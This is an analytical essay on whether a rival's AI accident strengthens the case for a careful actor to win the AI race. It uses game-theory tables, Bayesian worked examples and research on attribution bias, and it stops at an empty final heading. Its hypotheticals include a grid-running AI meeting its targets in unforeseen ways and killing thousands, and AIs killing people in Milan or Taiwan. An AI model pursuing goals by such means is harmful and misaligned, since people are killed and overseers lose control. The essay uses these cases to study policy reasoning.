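# The argument that a rival's AI disaster makes it more important for a responsible actor to win the race

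## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Several governments and companies are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that outperform human experts at most intellectual work. Many of the people involved also think such systems could cause a catastrophe. The responsible-leader argument is one way to hold both positions. It is that the most careful actor should reach advanced AI first, because otherwise someone less careful will. Under an extension called the accident argument, serious accidental harm from a rival's AI system shows that the rival is reckless and makes it more urgent for one's own side to win. Most versions concern the United States and China, though the same reasoning applies to two companies.

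Suppose a Chinese company's AI system runs electricity grids in several countries, and during a heat wave it cuts power to a large South Asian city for nine days, killing thirty thousand people. Investigators find no attacker and no order from Beijing. The system was meeting its targets in a way its developers had not foreseen. In Washington, one official tells the president that now is the time to stop, because the same thing could happen to the United States and both governments finally have a reason to talk. A second official, who has read the same file, gives nearly the opposite advice. She says the people who let this happen are a year behind, and if the United States stops, they will get there first and the next disaster will reach beyond one city. She concludes that the United States must now win the race.

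The second official is making the accident argument. An official in Beijing could just as easily make it after an American accident.

### The six premises

Her advice depends on at least six premises:

1. The accident shows that the rival is reckless.
2. Our side is more careful.
3. Someone will build advanced AI whatever we do.
4. Racing makes us likelier to arrive first.
5. Racing does not destroy our carefulness.
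6. No enforceable agreement to hold back is available.

The responsible-leader argument already depends on five of the six claims, and the fatal accident adds only the sixth, the claim about recklessness. A blackout in South Asia is not direct evidence about whether hurrying would wreck American safety work or whether inspectors could police a treaty. Someone who rejected the responsible-leader argument on either of those grounds before the accident still has the same objection afterward.

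The new fact can still tip the balance, and some invented numbers show how. Say the two sides are equally likely to arrive first if ours takes its time, while racing gives us a 70% chance. Our system carries a 10% risk of disaster if we build it slowly and 20% if we hurry. We put the rival's risk at 30% before the accident and at 50% after it. The overall chance of disaster, counting only the system that arrives first, comes out like this:

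| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| We take our time | 20% | 30% |
| We race | 23% | 29% |

Racing makes disaster more likely before the accident and very slightly less likely after it, even though hurrying reduces safety by as much as before. The most defensible version of the accident argument is therefore that racing is dangerous, but the rival has turned out to be more dangerous still. The table depends on two large assumptions. The first is that the rival does not speed up in response to our racing. The second is that our own figures of 10% and 20% stay the same, which is right only if the accident was evidence about the rival and not about the kind of machine both sides are building.

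The argument also assumes that arriving first is enough. If the careful side finishes in March and the reckless side in September, the world still gets the reckless side's system, so winning prevents the next blackout only if the winner can then stop the loser or protect everyone from what the loser builds. People who make the responsible-leader argument usually answer that whoever gets advanced AI first will be so far ahead that the others must accept its terms. The table depends on that claim too, since it leaves out whoever comes second.

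### Races, leads and two games

Here, an accident is serious harm from an AI system that its developer did not intend. The term excludes attacks and deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a pathogen. A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that could change what people believe or do about larger risks. The blackout would be both. An accident that a company successfully conceals would not be a warning shot, while a foiled terrorist plot might be one without being an accident.

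A race is a kind of rivalry in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will arrive first. A lead is the time by which one side is ahead of the next in AI capability. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older.

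Leads matter to safety because of the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between putting effort into getting ahead and putting it into avoiding disaster. While a developer spends a month on testing, its rival catches up. A developer with a two-year lead can accept that delay, but one with a two-week lead probably feels that it cannot.

Whether two sides can escape a race depends largely on whether each would still race if it were sure the other was holding back. Game theory has a standard model for each answer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. People often use the term for AI companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In each cell of the table below, our payoff comes first, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

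| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gets us 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because each side would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. Only changing the payoffs would help, such as by adding a penalty big enough to make cheating unattractive.

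An assurance game, or trust dilemma, differs in one respect. Each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that joint restraint now ranks above racing alone. This might describe two governments that both think a hurried system could kill their own citizens. Each side's best choice now depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If *p* is our estimate of the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* to us and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so we should hold back whenever *p* is above one half.

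In terms of the two tables, the officials disagree about what the blackout changed. The first official thinks it changed the payoffs. Racing alone no longer looks attractive, so a prisoner's dilemma may have become an assurance game, and agreement has become possible. The second official thinks the blackout lowered *p*, because a government that lets its companies run a city's grid on a half-understood system can't be trusted to keep a promise. If *p* has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, racing becomes the better choice even in the assurance game. The officials could both be right, in which case the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The claim that no enforceable agreement is available also has different implications in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma an agreement needs enforcement, while in an assurance game it may be enough for each side to see what the other is doing.

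### Who says that the careful should lead

The simple version of the argument is several years old. A 2023 essay in Time said that people inside AI laboratories feared that if they did not sprint forward, someone less responsible would. It objected that somebody could in theory win a classic arms race, but not this one. Public statements of the time mostly did not mention responsibility. Mateusz collects several in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so that China moved faster. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had made much the same point in 2021. According to Mateusz, the idea of a race for control of the world's future, rather than another economic contest, became prominent only in 2024.

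Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much of that in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, which appeared that year. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* begins by arguing that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. The chapter argues that a dictatorship with such a lead could impose its will abroad and make its rule at home permanent.

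Safety enters Aschenbrenner's argument later, as something a lead makes possible. He expected an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and thought the leading country might have to pause for six months in the middle of it or devote much of its computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could use some of its lead to do this, but a country two months ahead would have no margin. He therefore claimed only that carefulness survives a race that one side is winning easily, which is a weaker and more believable claim than premise 5.

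He called a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that if Washington and Beijing took AI seriously enough to fear it, both would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good, so the temptation to cheat would grow along with the fear. He thought the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and a secret crash programme could not have overwhelmed the other. An agreement on superintelligence would be more like disarmament to almost nothing, where a small breach decides the outcome. Under his own plan, the United States would wait until its victory was plain, then offer its rivals non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules. If he was right, a frightening accident would do little to bring an agreement closer. He also warned that a China willing to apply less caution could outrun the United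 States. On that view, an accident in China might suggest that the American lead is smaller than it looked, although it might equally delay the rival by a year of repairs and inquiries.

The argument relies heavily on the Gulf War comparison, which Mateusz gives reasons to doubt. He separates the American race argument into four theses: that some achievable AI would give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage" (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for an advantage sufficient for complete world domination), that the United States having such an advantage would be good, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing is still the best bet once other countries react. He mainly doubts the third. The United States was vastly stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, but failed in all three to get the government it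 wanted. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether winning would bring complete domination over the losers.

Both sides can thus cite Iraq, but for different tasks. The same military that destroyed an army in the desert in four days could not run the country afterwards. Under the accident argument, the winner's task is somewhere between the two. It must be able to stop China, a large, nuclear-armed state, from training and running AI systems in buildings on its own territory, but it need not govern the country. Neither war provides much evidence of how hard that is.

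Amodei has made the responsible-leader argument more often than any other head of an AI company, and more cautiously than Aschenbrenner. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* he wrote that restrictions on chip exports would determine which of two possible worlds came about in 2026 and 2027. If China could get millions of advanced chips, it and the United States would both have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and he thought their temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. Anthropic made the same argument in its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the demand that democracies keep the lead came first and the security risks of AI second.

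In an interview that month with Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk newsletter, Amodei explained how this was meant to help with safety. If the two countries are level at every stage, he said, each has every reason to keep pushing, and the United States must worry about being dominated and about whether China's systems are safe. If the United States is two years ahead, perhaps it can spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. It could get such a lead by speeding up or by holding China back, but he acknowledged that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the gap without using up that time. He added that the whole plan might prove futile.

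Premises 4 and 5 are about racing, but Amodei's preferred policy is largely to slow the rival instead, so the argument depends less on premise 5. Someone persuaded by his reasoning could conclude from the blackout that China should get fewer chips and that American companies don't need to move any faster.

The fullest statement of the argument is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of some 20,000 words that Amodei published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies, which include the responsible-leader argument, than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company abstained, competitors close behind it would do the work instead. Even if every company in the democracies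 stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and with no real means of enforcement he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. These claims closely match premises 3 and 6 above. He proposed the same remedy as before, which is to deny autocracies chips for a few years so that the democracies can "spend" the resulting buffer on building more carefully while still winning comfortably.

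Amodei acknowledged that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. A reader on an online forum asked why he rejects fatalism about AI turning on its makers but accepts it about slowing down. The objection has some merit, because his case that catastrophe is avoidable relies on effort and ingenuity over several years, while his case that an agreement is out of reach allows little for either. Premise 3 may also be partly self-fulfilling. As of early 2025, Mateusz found no clear sign that the Chinese leadership was seeking world-dominating AI, as opposed to useful applications and national strength. Mateusz also warned that an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that the picture of national danger in *Situational Awareness* helps to bring that danger about.

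By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had widened the plan into a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, withhold them from adversaries and coordinate safety rules. Membership would be attractive enough that other states would want to join, and ideally the whole world eventually would. The plan therefore allows for an agreement with rivals, but it would begin among democracies, and a rival would join by meeting the coalition's standards. Amodei still held that a lead in AI would bring decisive power, and he compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

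The American government has mostly talked about winning the race, and not about taking care. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, of July 2025, opens with the statement that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. "Just like we won the space race," the White House said, the country and its allies must win this one, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025). The plan's dozens of items include research on controlling AI systems, a programme for evaluating them and a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. But the reasons it gives for winning are prosperity, competitiveness and national security. A government that argues this way needs only premises 3 and 4, and doesn't have to show that it is more careful than anyone else. Officials have continued to assert premise 3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent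 said in September 2026 that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What "responsible" means

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the responsible side to win, but they say little about the rival's laboratory safety. Their main charge against the Chinese government is that it would use a working system for surveillance, repression and conquest. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's staff seemed to be "smart, curious researchers"; he objected to the authoritarian state they answer to. A dictatorship would worry him a great deal even if it handled AI carefully. So "responsible" covers two qualities, competence at keeping an AI system under control and decency in the use of power, and a country could have either without the other.

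An accident is evidence about the first quality. The blackout might show that the Chinese company tested badly or that its regulator was inattentive, but it would reveal almost nothing new about the Chinese government's intentions. A rival's accident should therefore change little for someone who wants to race because they fear tyranny. If such a person cites the accident as the reason for a new urgency, they were probably already convinced. The second official in Washington may be that sort of person. The accident argument itself applies to people who worry about loss of control.

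Amodei is one of those people too, and in one place he makes an inference that looks very like premise 1. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some other AI companies have shown "disturbing negligence" about the sexualisation of children in today's models, which makes him doubt that they will deal properly with the risk of future models acting on their own. Here he judges the character of Anthropic's competitors from a past failure, but he concludes that there must be a law. He does not say that Anthropic must therefore beat them.

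Premise 6 makes the difference. American companies live under one legislature, as he told Schneider, and a rule that binds Anthropic also binds OpenAI and Google. Between the United States and China he saw only "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above the two. He therefore treats evidence of recklessness as a reason for regulation where a common authority exists, and the same evidence could be a reason to race only where there is no such authority. Much of the disagreement over the accident argument is about whether the lack of a common authority is fixed, or whether a bad enough accident could change it.

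Amodei told Schneider that he doubted Beijing would cooperate, but that a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatened human civilisation might change the situation. He said that producing such evidence should be the first task of those who want a pause. This view fits poorly with the accident argument, although people may not see a Chinese accident as evidence that AI endangers everyone.

### The accident version

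Hardly anyone has defended the accident argument at length in its own right, but parts of it appear in serious policy writing. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, of the Center for a New American Security, came close to premise 1 in a *Foreign Affairs* article of May 2023, before there was any large AI accident to point to. In the passage that CNAS (2023) reproduces, they wrote that this would not be the first time Beijing's haste had "invited disaster". But the policy attached to their work was to restrain the rival. Introducing them in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe suggested that limits on China's chips may make an AI disaster less likely.

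Otherwise, writers mainly bring up the accident argument as something they expect other people to say. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, discuss it in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any survivable disaster to come from an AI much weaker than the kind they fear most, so people could still argue about what it proved. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon, and the AI companies respond that the real danger was the wrong people having the technology, so the companies must rush ahead and build a better defence. This is misuse rather than an accident, but the disaster is still treated as a reason to go faster. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this may be too cynical. They also point out that some US officials already wanted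 to overthrow the government of Iraq, and used the attacks of September 2001 as an excuse to do so even though Iraq was largely unrelated to them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to artificial general intelligence, makes a more exact prediction. Its model implies that a warning shot will not by itself slow a winner-takes-all race, and will accelerate one if the players rate their own chances of a safe outcome above their rival's. A worldwide disaster hurts each side equally, whoever causes it. If both are equally likely to cause one, fear of it does not affect the choice between going first and letting the other go first. But if a side believes it is the safer of the two, the more damage it fears, the more reason it has to get there first. Both sides can believe this about themselves at the same time. The paper presents this as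 a warning about how actors will behave, and looks to rules that change the payoffs, such as making developers liable for the harm they cause, as a way out.

The most direct discussion of nationality is in a comment on an online forum, which carries little authority. Someone had suggested that an accident killing a million people would be enough to end the race. The commenter hoped so, but thought it would depend on who or what killed whom, and on whether it was really an accident. In the commenter's view, there would probably be pressure against racing if an American AI caused a nuclear strike on Milan because a user wanted the 2026 Olympics moved. But the race could speed up if a Chinese AI killed millions in Taiwan to create an opening for China to seize the island.

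The two cases differ in more than the maker's nationality. Destroying Milan benefits nobody, but the deaths in Taiwan benefit the government whose side the AI is on, so the second case is hard to tell from an attack. An attack would give the United States reasons to arm itself whether or not anyone in China had been careless. The claim about accidents is stranger, and testing it would require two cases with the same blackout and the same thirty thousand dead, differing only in whether a Chinese or an American company made the grid software.

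## Does a rival's accident show that the rival is reckless or that the technology is dangerous?

A blackout that kills thirty thousand people could mean that the company behind the grid software was careless, or that nobody yet knows how to control such software, in which case a careful company would have been only a little safer. The accident argument works only if the blackout shows carelessness. But the blackout is evidence about both the company and the technology, and whatever it shows about the technology applies to our own side too.

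### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard method for deciding how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For each possible explanation, we multiply how likely it seemed beforehand by how likely it made the evidence. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products to get the updated probability of each explanation.

Suppose the president's advisers had written down some numbers before the blackout. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The advisers gave a 50% chance that the rival was reckless. They gave a 30% chance that the technology was hazardous even in careful hands. Otherwise they considered it manageable, meaning that a careful developer would rarely have an accident. They saw no connection between the two questions, so they had four combinations to consider:

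| | Belief before | Chance of an accident | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival careful, technology manageable | 35% | 2% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Rival reckless, technology manageable | 35% | 20% | 7.0% | 38% |
| Rival careful, technology hazardous | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 25% |
| Rival reckless, technology hazardous | 15% | 40% | 6.0% | 33% |

The products add up to 18.2%, which is the risk of an accident that the advisers should have expected from the rival before the blackout. After the blackout, the two "reckless" rows add up to 71%, up from 50%, and the two "hazardous" rows add up to 58%, up from 30%. So premise 1 is partly right, because the accident is evidence that the rival is reckless. But the accident should change the advisers' opinion of the technology more than their opinion of the rival.

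The same beliefs give a forecast for the next system that each side builds:

| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the rival | 18.2% | 28.4% |
| Risk from our own careful project | 10.4% | 18.2% |

The official who wants to race can point out that the gap between the two projects' risks has widened from 7.8 percentage points to 10.2. The official who wants to stop can reply that a careful American project now looks as dangerous as the Chinese one did the day before the blackout. Both are right about the numbers. In proportion, though, the gap has shrunk, because the Chinese project was 1.75 times as risky as the American one and is now 1.56 times as risky. Both winning and losing have become more dangerous, and the right response depends on how much racing changes the odds of winning.

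The example takes premise 2 for granted, since it treats our own side as certain to be careful. It also assumes that nobody fixes anything after the accident. A company that has just blacked out a city might spend a year on safety, and its competitors might learn from the inquiry, so both figures in the right-hand column could be too high.

Before the accident, the advisers' two questions were unrelated, but afterwards the answer to one affects the answer to the other. If the advisers learned for certain that the rival had been careful, they should raise their probability that the technology is hazardous to 87%, because carelessness could no longer explain the blackout. If they learned that the rival had been reckless, they should lower it to 46%. Statisticians call this explaining away. It means that misjudging the rival also distorts our estimate of our own risk. Someone who too quickly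 becomes certain that the rival was reckless will put the risk of our own project at 14.9% instead of 18.2%.

A second blackout from the same company would raise the advisers' probability that the company is reckless only from 71% to 74%, but their probability that the technology is hazardous would rise from 58% to 73%. With these numbers, a reckless company has an accident only one time in five if its technology is manageable, so two in a row are more likely if the technology is hazardous. The calculation leaves out the possibility that both blackouts came from the same fault, which would count against the company because it had failed to fix a problem it knew about.

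### What would change the reading

Each row below changes one thing about the example and gives the beliefs after the accident.

| | Rival reckless | Technology hazardous | Risk from rival | Risk from our own project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example as above | 71% | 58% | 28.4% | 18.2% |
| Advisers were already 90% sure the rival was reckless | 96% | 48% | 29.1% | 15.4% |
| Advisers had thought recklessness only 10% likely | 22% | 78% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
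| Investigators find that the company skipped a standard test | 97% | 32% | 26.0% | 10.9% |
| Investigators find no skipped test | 50% | 79% | 30.3% | 24.2% |
| The company hid the accident | 88% | 51% | 28.9% | 16.3% |
| The two sides use unrelated methods | 71% | 58% (rival's only) | 28.4% | 10.4% |

The risk from the rival stays between 26% and 30% throughout, while the risk from our own project ranges from 10.4% to 24.2%. With these inputs, investigating the rival's accident would mainly change our estimate of the risk from our own system.

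Known differences in safety practice are a problem for the accident argument. If advisers already considered the rival reckless, they learn almost nothing new about it from an accident, which raises their confidence only from, say, 90% to 96%. An accident at a company with an excellent safety record should cause the most alarm, because it would suggest that excellent safety practice isn't enough.

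A visible technical cause separates the two explanations better than anything else in the table. The two rows about testing assume that investigators would find a skipped test 5% of the time if the company was careful, 80% of the time if it was reckless and the technology manageable, and 40% of the time if it was reckless and the technology hazardous. If they find one, our own risk falls almost to its starting level. If they don't, the blackout is no longer evidence of recklessness, and the belief that the company was reckless returns to 50%. In the South Asian case, investigators found that the system had met its targets in a way its developers had not foreseen. That finding points towards the technology, unless an ordinary test would have exposed the behaviour and nobody ran it.

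In the table, concealment is evidence of recklessness because a reckless company is assumed to be three times as likely as a careful one to hide an accident. But some governments hide every embarrassment, whoever caused it. Their secrecy is no evidence either way, because it is equally likely after a careful company's accident and a reckless one's. A company that hides an accident also usually hides the cause, so the advisers lose the finding that would help them most.

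The last row gives the accident argument its strongest support. If our methods had nothing in common with the rival's, its disaster would be no evidence about our own system, and the gap would widen to 18 points. But the leading American and Chinese developers build the same broad kind of system, a large neural network that they train on huge amounts of data and then refine by rewarding good results. They may test and deploy it quite differently. If the advisers gave an even chance that the rival's hazard also applied to our system, our risk would be about 14.3%.

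A rival's accident could also reveal a failure on the American side if the two sides' systems are related. Suppose the Chinese company had built its grid software on a model that an American company had released openly, or had trained its own system on an American model's answers. The flaw might then have come from the American model, in which case American testing missed it too. The blackout would then be evidence against premise 2, that our side is more careful. The Chinese company could still deserve blame for putting such a model in charge of a power grid.

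Finally, the result depends on how dangerous people thought the technology was before the accident. Someone who gave "hazardous" a 5% chance before the blackout should end up at 14%, and should be 86% sure that the rival was reckless. Someone who started at 60% should end up at 83% on the technology and 63% on the rival. The gap between their estimates for the technology grows from 55 points to 68, although they saw the same evidence and neither made a mistake. The two officials in Washington may disagree for this reason. If so, more argument about the blackout won't bring them together, and they would do better to discuss why their initial estimates differed.

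### Why an accident abroad looks like recklessness

Some disagreement comes from a well-documented mistake called the attribution error, in which people blame an actor's harmful act on its character when circumstances or chance explain the act better. Psychologists who study this mistake in individuals mostly call it correspondence bias, and they use that name for good acts as well as harmful ones.

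*Correspondence Bias* lists four basic experimental designs for studying the bias. In the best known, which Edward Jones and Victor Harris introduced in 1967, people read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. They tended to think the writer believed what the essay said, even when they knew the writer had been assigned a side. In the "quizmaster" design, one person makes up difficult questions from his own knowledge and another tries to answer them. Onlookers conclude that the questioner is better informed, although anyone can seem well informed when choosing the questions.

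The basic finding has held up. The large Many Labs 2 project successfully replicated one essay experiment in 2018, according to *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three studies in which the bias persisted even though people had full information about the circumstances and their effect on behaviour. It survived attempts to train people out of it and appeared even when avoiding it took only a simple subtraction.

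Those studies also found that the bias extends to inanimate objects, which complicates its use against the accident argument. Someone who habitually blames the nature of things could as easily blame the machine as the company that made it, and would then lean towards concluding that the technology is hazardous. Some other factor must therefore explain why people blame the foreign company.

People may blame a rival's accident on the rival because of a double standard. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, states tend to attribute their own aggression to their situation and other states' aggression to their disposition. An American with the same habit would blame an American blackout on the difficulty of the problem and a Chinese blackout on the character of the Chinese. The evidence that individuals explain their own behavior differently from other people's is weaker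 than textbooks long suggested. Across many experiments, the average difference is about zero after correcting for unpublished results. But the difference does appear for negative events, which would include an accident that kills thirty thousand people.

Culture may matter too. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, reviews research in which American observers prefer simple explanations based on character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. That might make Washington quicker than Beijing to blame the other side's accident on recklessness. But Abbe also reports that Chinese observers take a more negative view of the United States than Americans take of China, so the two differences could roughly cancel out. Trying to see things from the rival's side is an unreliable remedy. It sometimes helps negotiators, but it can deepen suspicion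 when people already feel threatened.

The laboratory findings also need care because people in the essay experiments knew that the writer had no choice. The advisers don't know how hard the grid software was to control, which is the relevant circumstance here. Gilbert and Malone, in a 1995 review of the research, give the general rule that observers should not infer a disposition from behaviour when a strong enough outside force pushed towards it. The worked example follows that rule. If the technology is hazardous, a reckless company is only a third more likely than a careful one to have an accident (40% against 30%), so the accident reveals little about the company. If the technology is manageable, a reckless company is ten times more likely to have one. Inferring recklessness is therefore a mistake only to the extent that people have overlooked the possibility that the technology is hazardous.

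### How states explain what rivals do

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis listed ways in which governments misjudge each other, drawing on both diplomatic history and experiments. He complained that some colleagues who borrowed from psychology forgot that states are not individuals. He began with the idea that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He did not think this was necessarily irrational, since nobody can revise a well-supported theory every time an odd fact turns up. But he thought governments were more likely to cling to an established view than to abandon one too easily.

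Several of his hypotheses apply closely to accidents. He suggests that people usually attribute another state's unwelcome actions to causes inside that state, and that if they are harmed, they tend to assume the other side intended it. He also suggests that governments look more centralised and coordinated from outside than they are. An outsider may therefore see a programming mistake at one Chinese company as the conduct of "China", even if officials in Beijing didn't know about it until it was reported in the news.

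Jervis writes that in the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit which targets they bombed. The limits broke down partly because neither side could bomb as accurately as it believed. Each did damage it neither intended nor knew about, and the other side had to guess what the damage meant. Similarly, in the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. In both cases, governments saw deliberate policy in acts that the other side's leaders had not chosen.

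Training can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, though he adds that nobody could say which group was more accurate. The officials who would advise a president after a foreign AI disaster have mostly spent their careers looking for threats. They may likewise see more threat in an ambiguous accident than others would, and it would be just as unclear whose reading was more accurate.

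Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and international politics* (1996) turned attribution error into a theory of how states acquire reputations and tested it against a rival account from deterrence theory, using crises before the First World War. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a column by Maeda Yuji of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, explains how the theory works for a state that has promised to protect an ally. The ally attributes a kept promise to circumstances, such as its own economic value to the protector, but blames a broken one on the protector's weak character. Under this theory, the protector can therefore get a reputation for weakness but never one for resolve.

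If this holds for AI, a rival could easily gain a reputation for recklessness and would struggle to lose it. Observers could attribute ten years without an accident to luck or to weaker systems, but they would take a single blackout as evidence that the rival is reckless.

Dale Copeland objected that the theory's result depends on whom a state regards as "other", since a long-standing ally might count as part of the team and get the benefit of the doubt. By his reasoning, Washington might see an accident at a British AI company as a warning about the technology, but would not see the same accident at a Chinese company that way. As NIDS recounts, later research has also challenged Mercer's conclusion that reputations are not worth fighting for. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, for example, found that states that had taken a hard line in past crises were less likely to face new challenges.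 If past behaviour predicts that much, inferring a state's character from it can't be merely a bias.

Nearly all of this research concerns resolve, the willingness to risk war. An AI accident is evidence about competence, and NIDS points out that scholars have paid much less attention to reputations for capability. Its example is Russia's army, whose reputation may have suffered from its performance in Ukraine. Foreign observers could judge that performance because they knew roughly how strong the enemy was, but an AI accident is harder to judge because nobody yet knows how difficult it is to control advanced AI.

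### The image of an enemy in bad faith

A fixed image of an enemy can make the problem worse than a general bias would. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, argued that leaders act on their images of their own and other states, whether or not those images are accurate. He studied John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, who assumed that the Soviet Union acted in bad faith. Dulles could then take hostile acts as confirmation and explain friendly ones as signs of weakness. Political scientists call this the "inherent bad faith" image, and hardly any behaviour can count against it.

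An official who held this image of China would blame the blackout on recklessness. If Beijing then imposed strict new safety rules, she might call them propaganda, or conclude that the Chinese programme was in trouble and that it was time to pull ahead. In terms of the worked example, she would be setting the chance of recklessness close to 100% and letting no evidence lower it. Because recklessness would explain away the blackout, she would treat it as little evidence that the technology itself is dangerous, and her estimate of the danger from her own country's project would stay too low.

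Such images do change, but slowly. Stalin died in 1953, and Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Eisenhower and Dulles took until 1956 to alter their view of the Soviet Union. In an AI race, a three-year delay could be longer than the leader's lead.

Power may add to the difficulty. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that feeling their state is powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which inflates the threats they perceive. Its evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the writings of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. The United States and China are the two strongest competitors in AI, so this effect could occur on both sides.

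### When the rival really is to blame

It can still be right to blame the rival. In the worked example, the accident is evidence that the rival is probably reckless, and someone who refused to say so for fear of bias would be wrong. A suspicious official may have reached the right conclusion through poor reasoning. Mercer (2005), in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, objected to the widespread belief that biases and emotion cause only mistakes.

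Jervis's example was Winston Churchill, who fitted ambiguous evidence about Hitler to what he already believed, just as Neville Chamberlain did. Churchill did not examine each Nazi move with an open mind to see whether the appeasers could explain it better, but his belief happened to be correct and Chamberlain's was wrong. Jervis also did not think that the Cold War was all a misunderstanding. In *Psychology and Security*, he wrote that he believed Soviet leaders would have kept trying to expand their influence for as long as they saw opportunities, and that greater American conciliation might have brought only a temporary détente.

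There is also a case for deliberately erring towards suspicion. Jervis thought that governments generally overestimate each other's hostility, but that correcting for this would not always serve their interests. An unnecessary arms race may do less harm than trusting a state that turns out to be an enemy. This argument is weaker for AI if hurrying can itself cause the disaster, because an unnecessary race is then no longer the less harmful mistake.

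The best evidence that the rival was at fault would be other companies' safety records. Suppose five careful companies had each run the same kind of grid software for just as long without an accident. Adding their records to the worked example raises the probability of "reckless" to 84% and lowers that of "hazardous" to 20%. The risk from our own careful project falls to 7.7%, which is lower than before the blackout. Premise 1 is then true in the sense that the accident argument needs, which is that the company was at fault and careful developers can manage the technology. The most advanced systems may have no such record, though, because only a few companies build them and none has run them for long.

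Jervis suggested several safeguards that would help the president's advisers work out which situation they were in. The simplest is to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their view of the rival. He also told decision-makers to be wary when several logically unconnected beliefs all support the same policy. The premises of the accident argument are largely independent of one another, but an official who wants to race will probably accept all of them.

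His other suggestion was to appoint people to argue for the unpopular explanation, ideally people who believe it. In 1962, several ships bound for Cuba had very large hatches and were riding high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo such as missiles. He thought that only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this. After the blackout, the equivalent would be to give an engineer the Chinese company's records and ask her to show that the same thing could have happened in Ohio.

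## Can either side show that it is the more responsible one?

The accident argument works only if our side is more careful than the rival by a margin that someone can estimate. In the invented example where the rival's accident risk makes racing the safer choice, our own system carries a 10% risk of disaster if we take our time and 20% if we hurry, and racing lowers the overall chance of disaster by one percentage point. Suppose the true figures are 12% and 24%. The overall chance of disaster is then 31% if we take our time and nearly 32% if we race, so racing is again more dangerous. The example is deliberately close, and a much less careful rival would leave more room for error. But an official who uses the argument still needs some idea of the size of her own side's risk.

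### What an outsider could check

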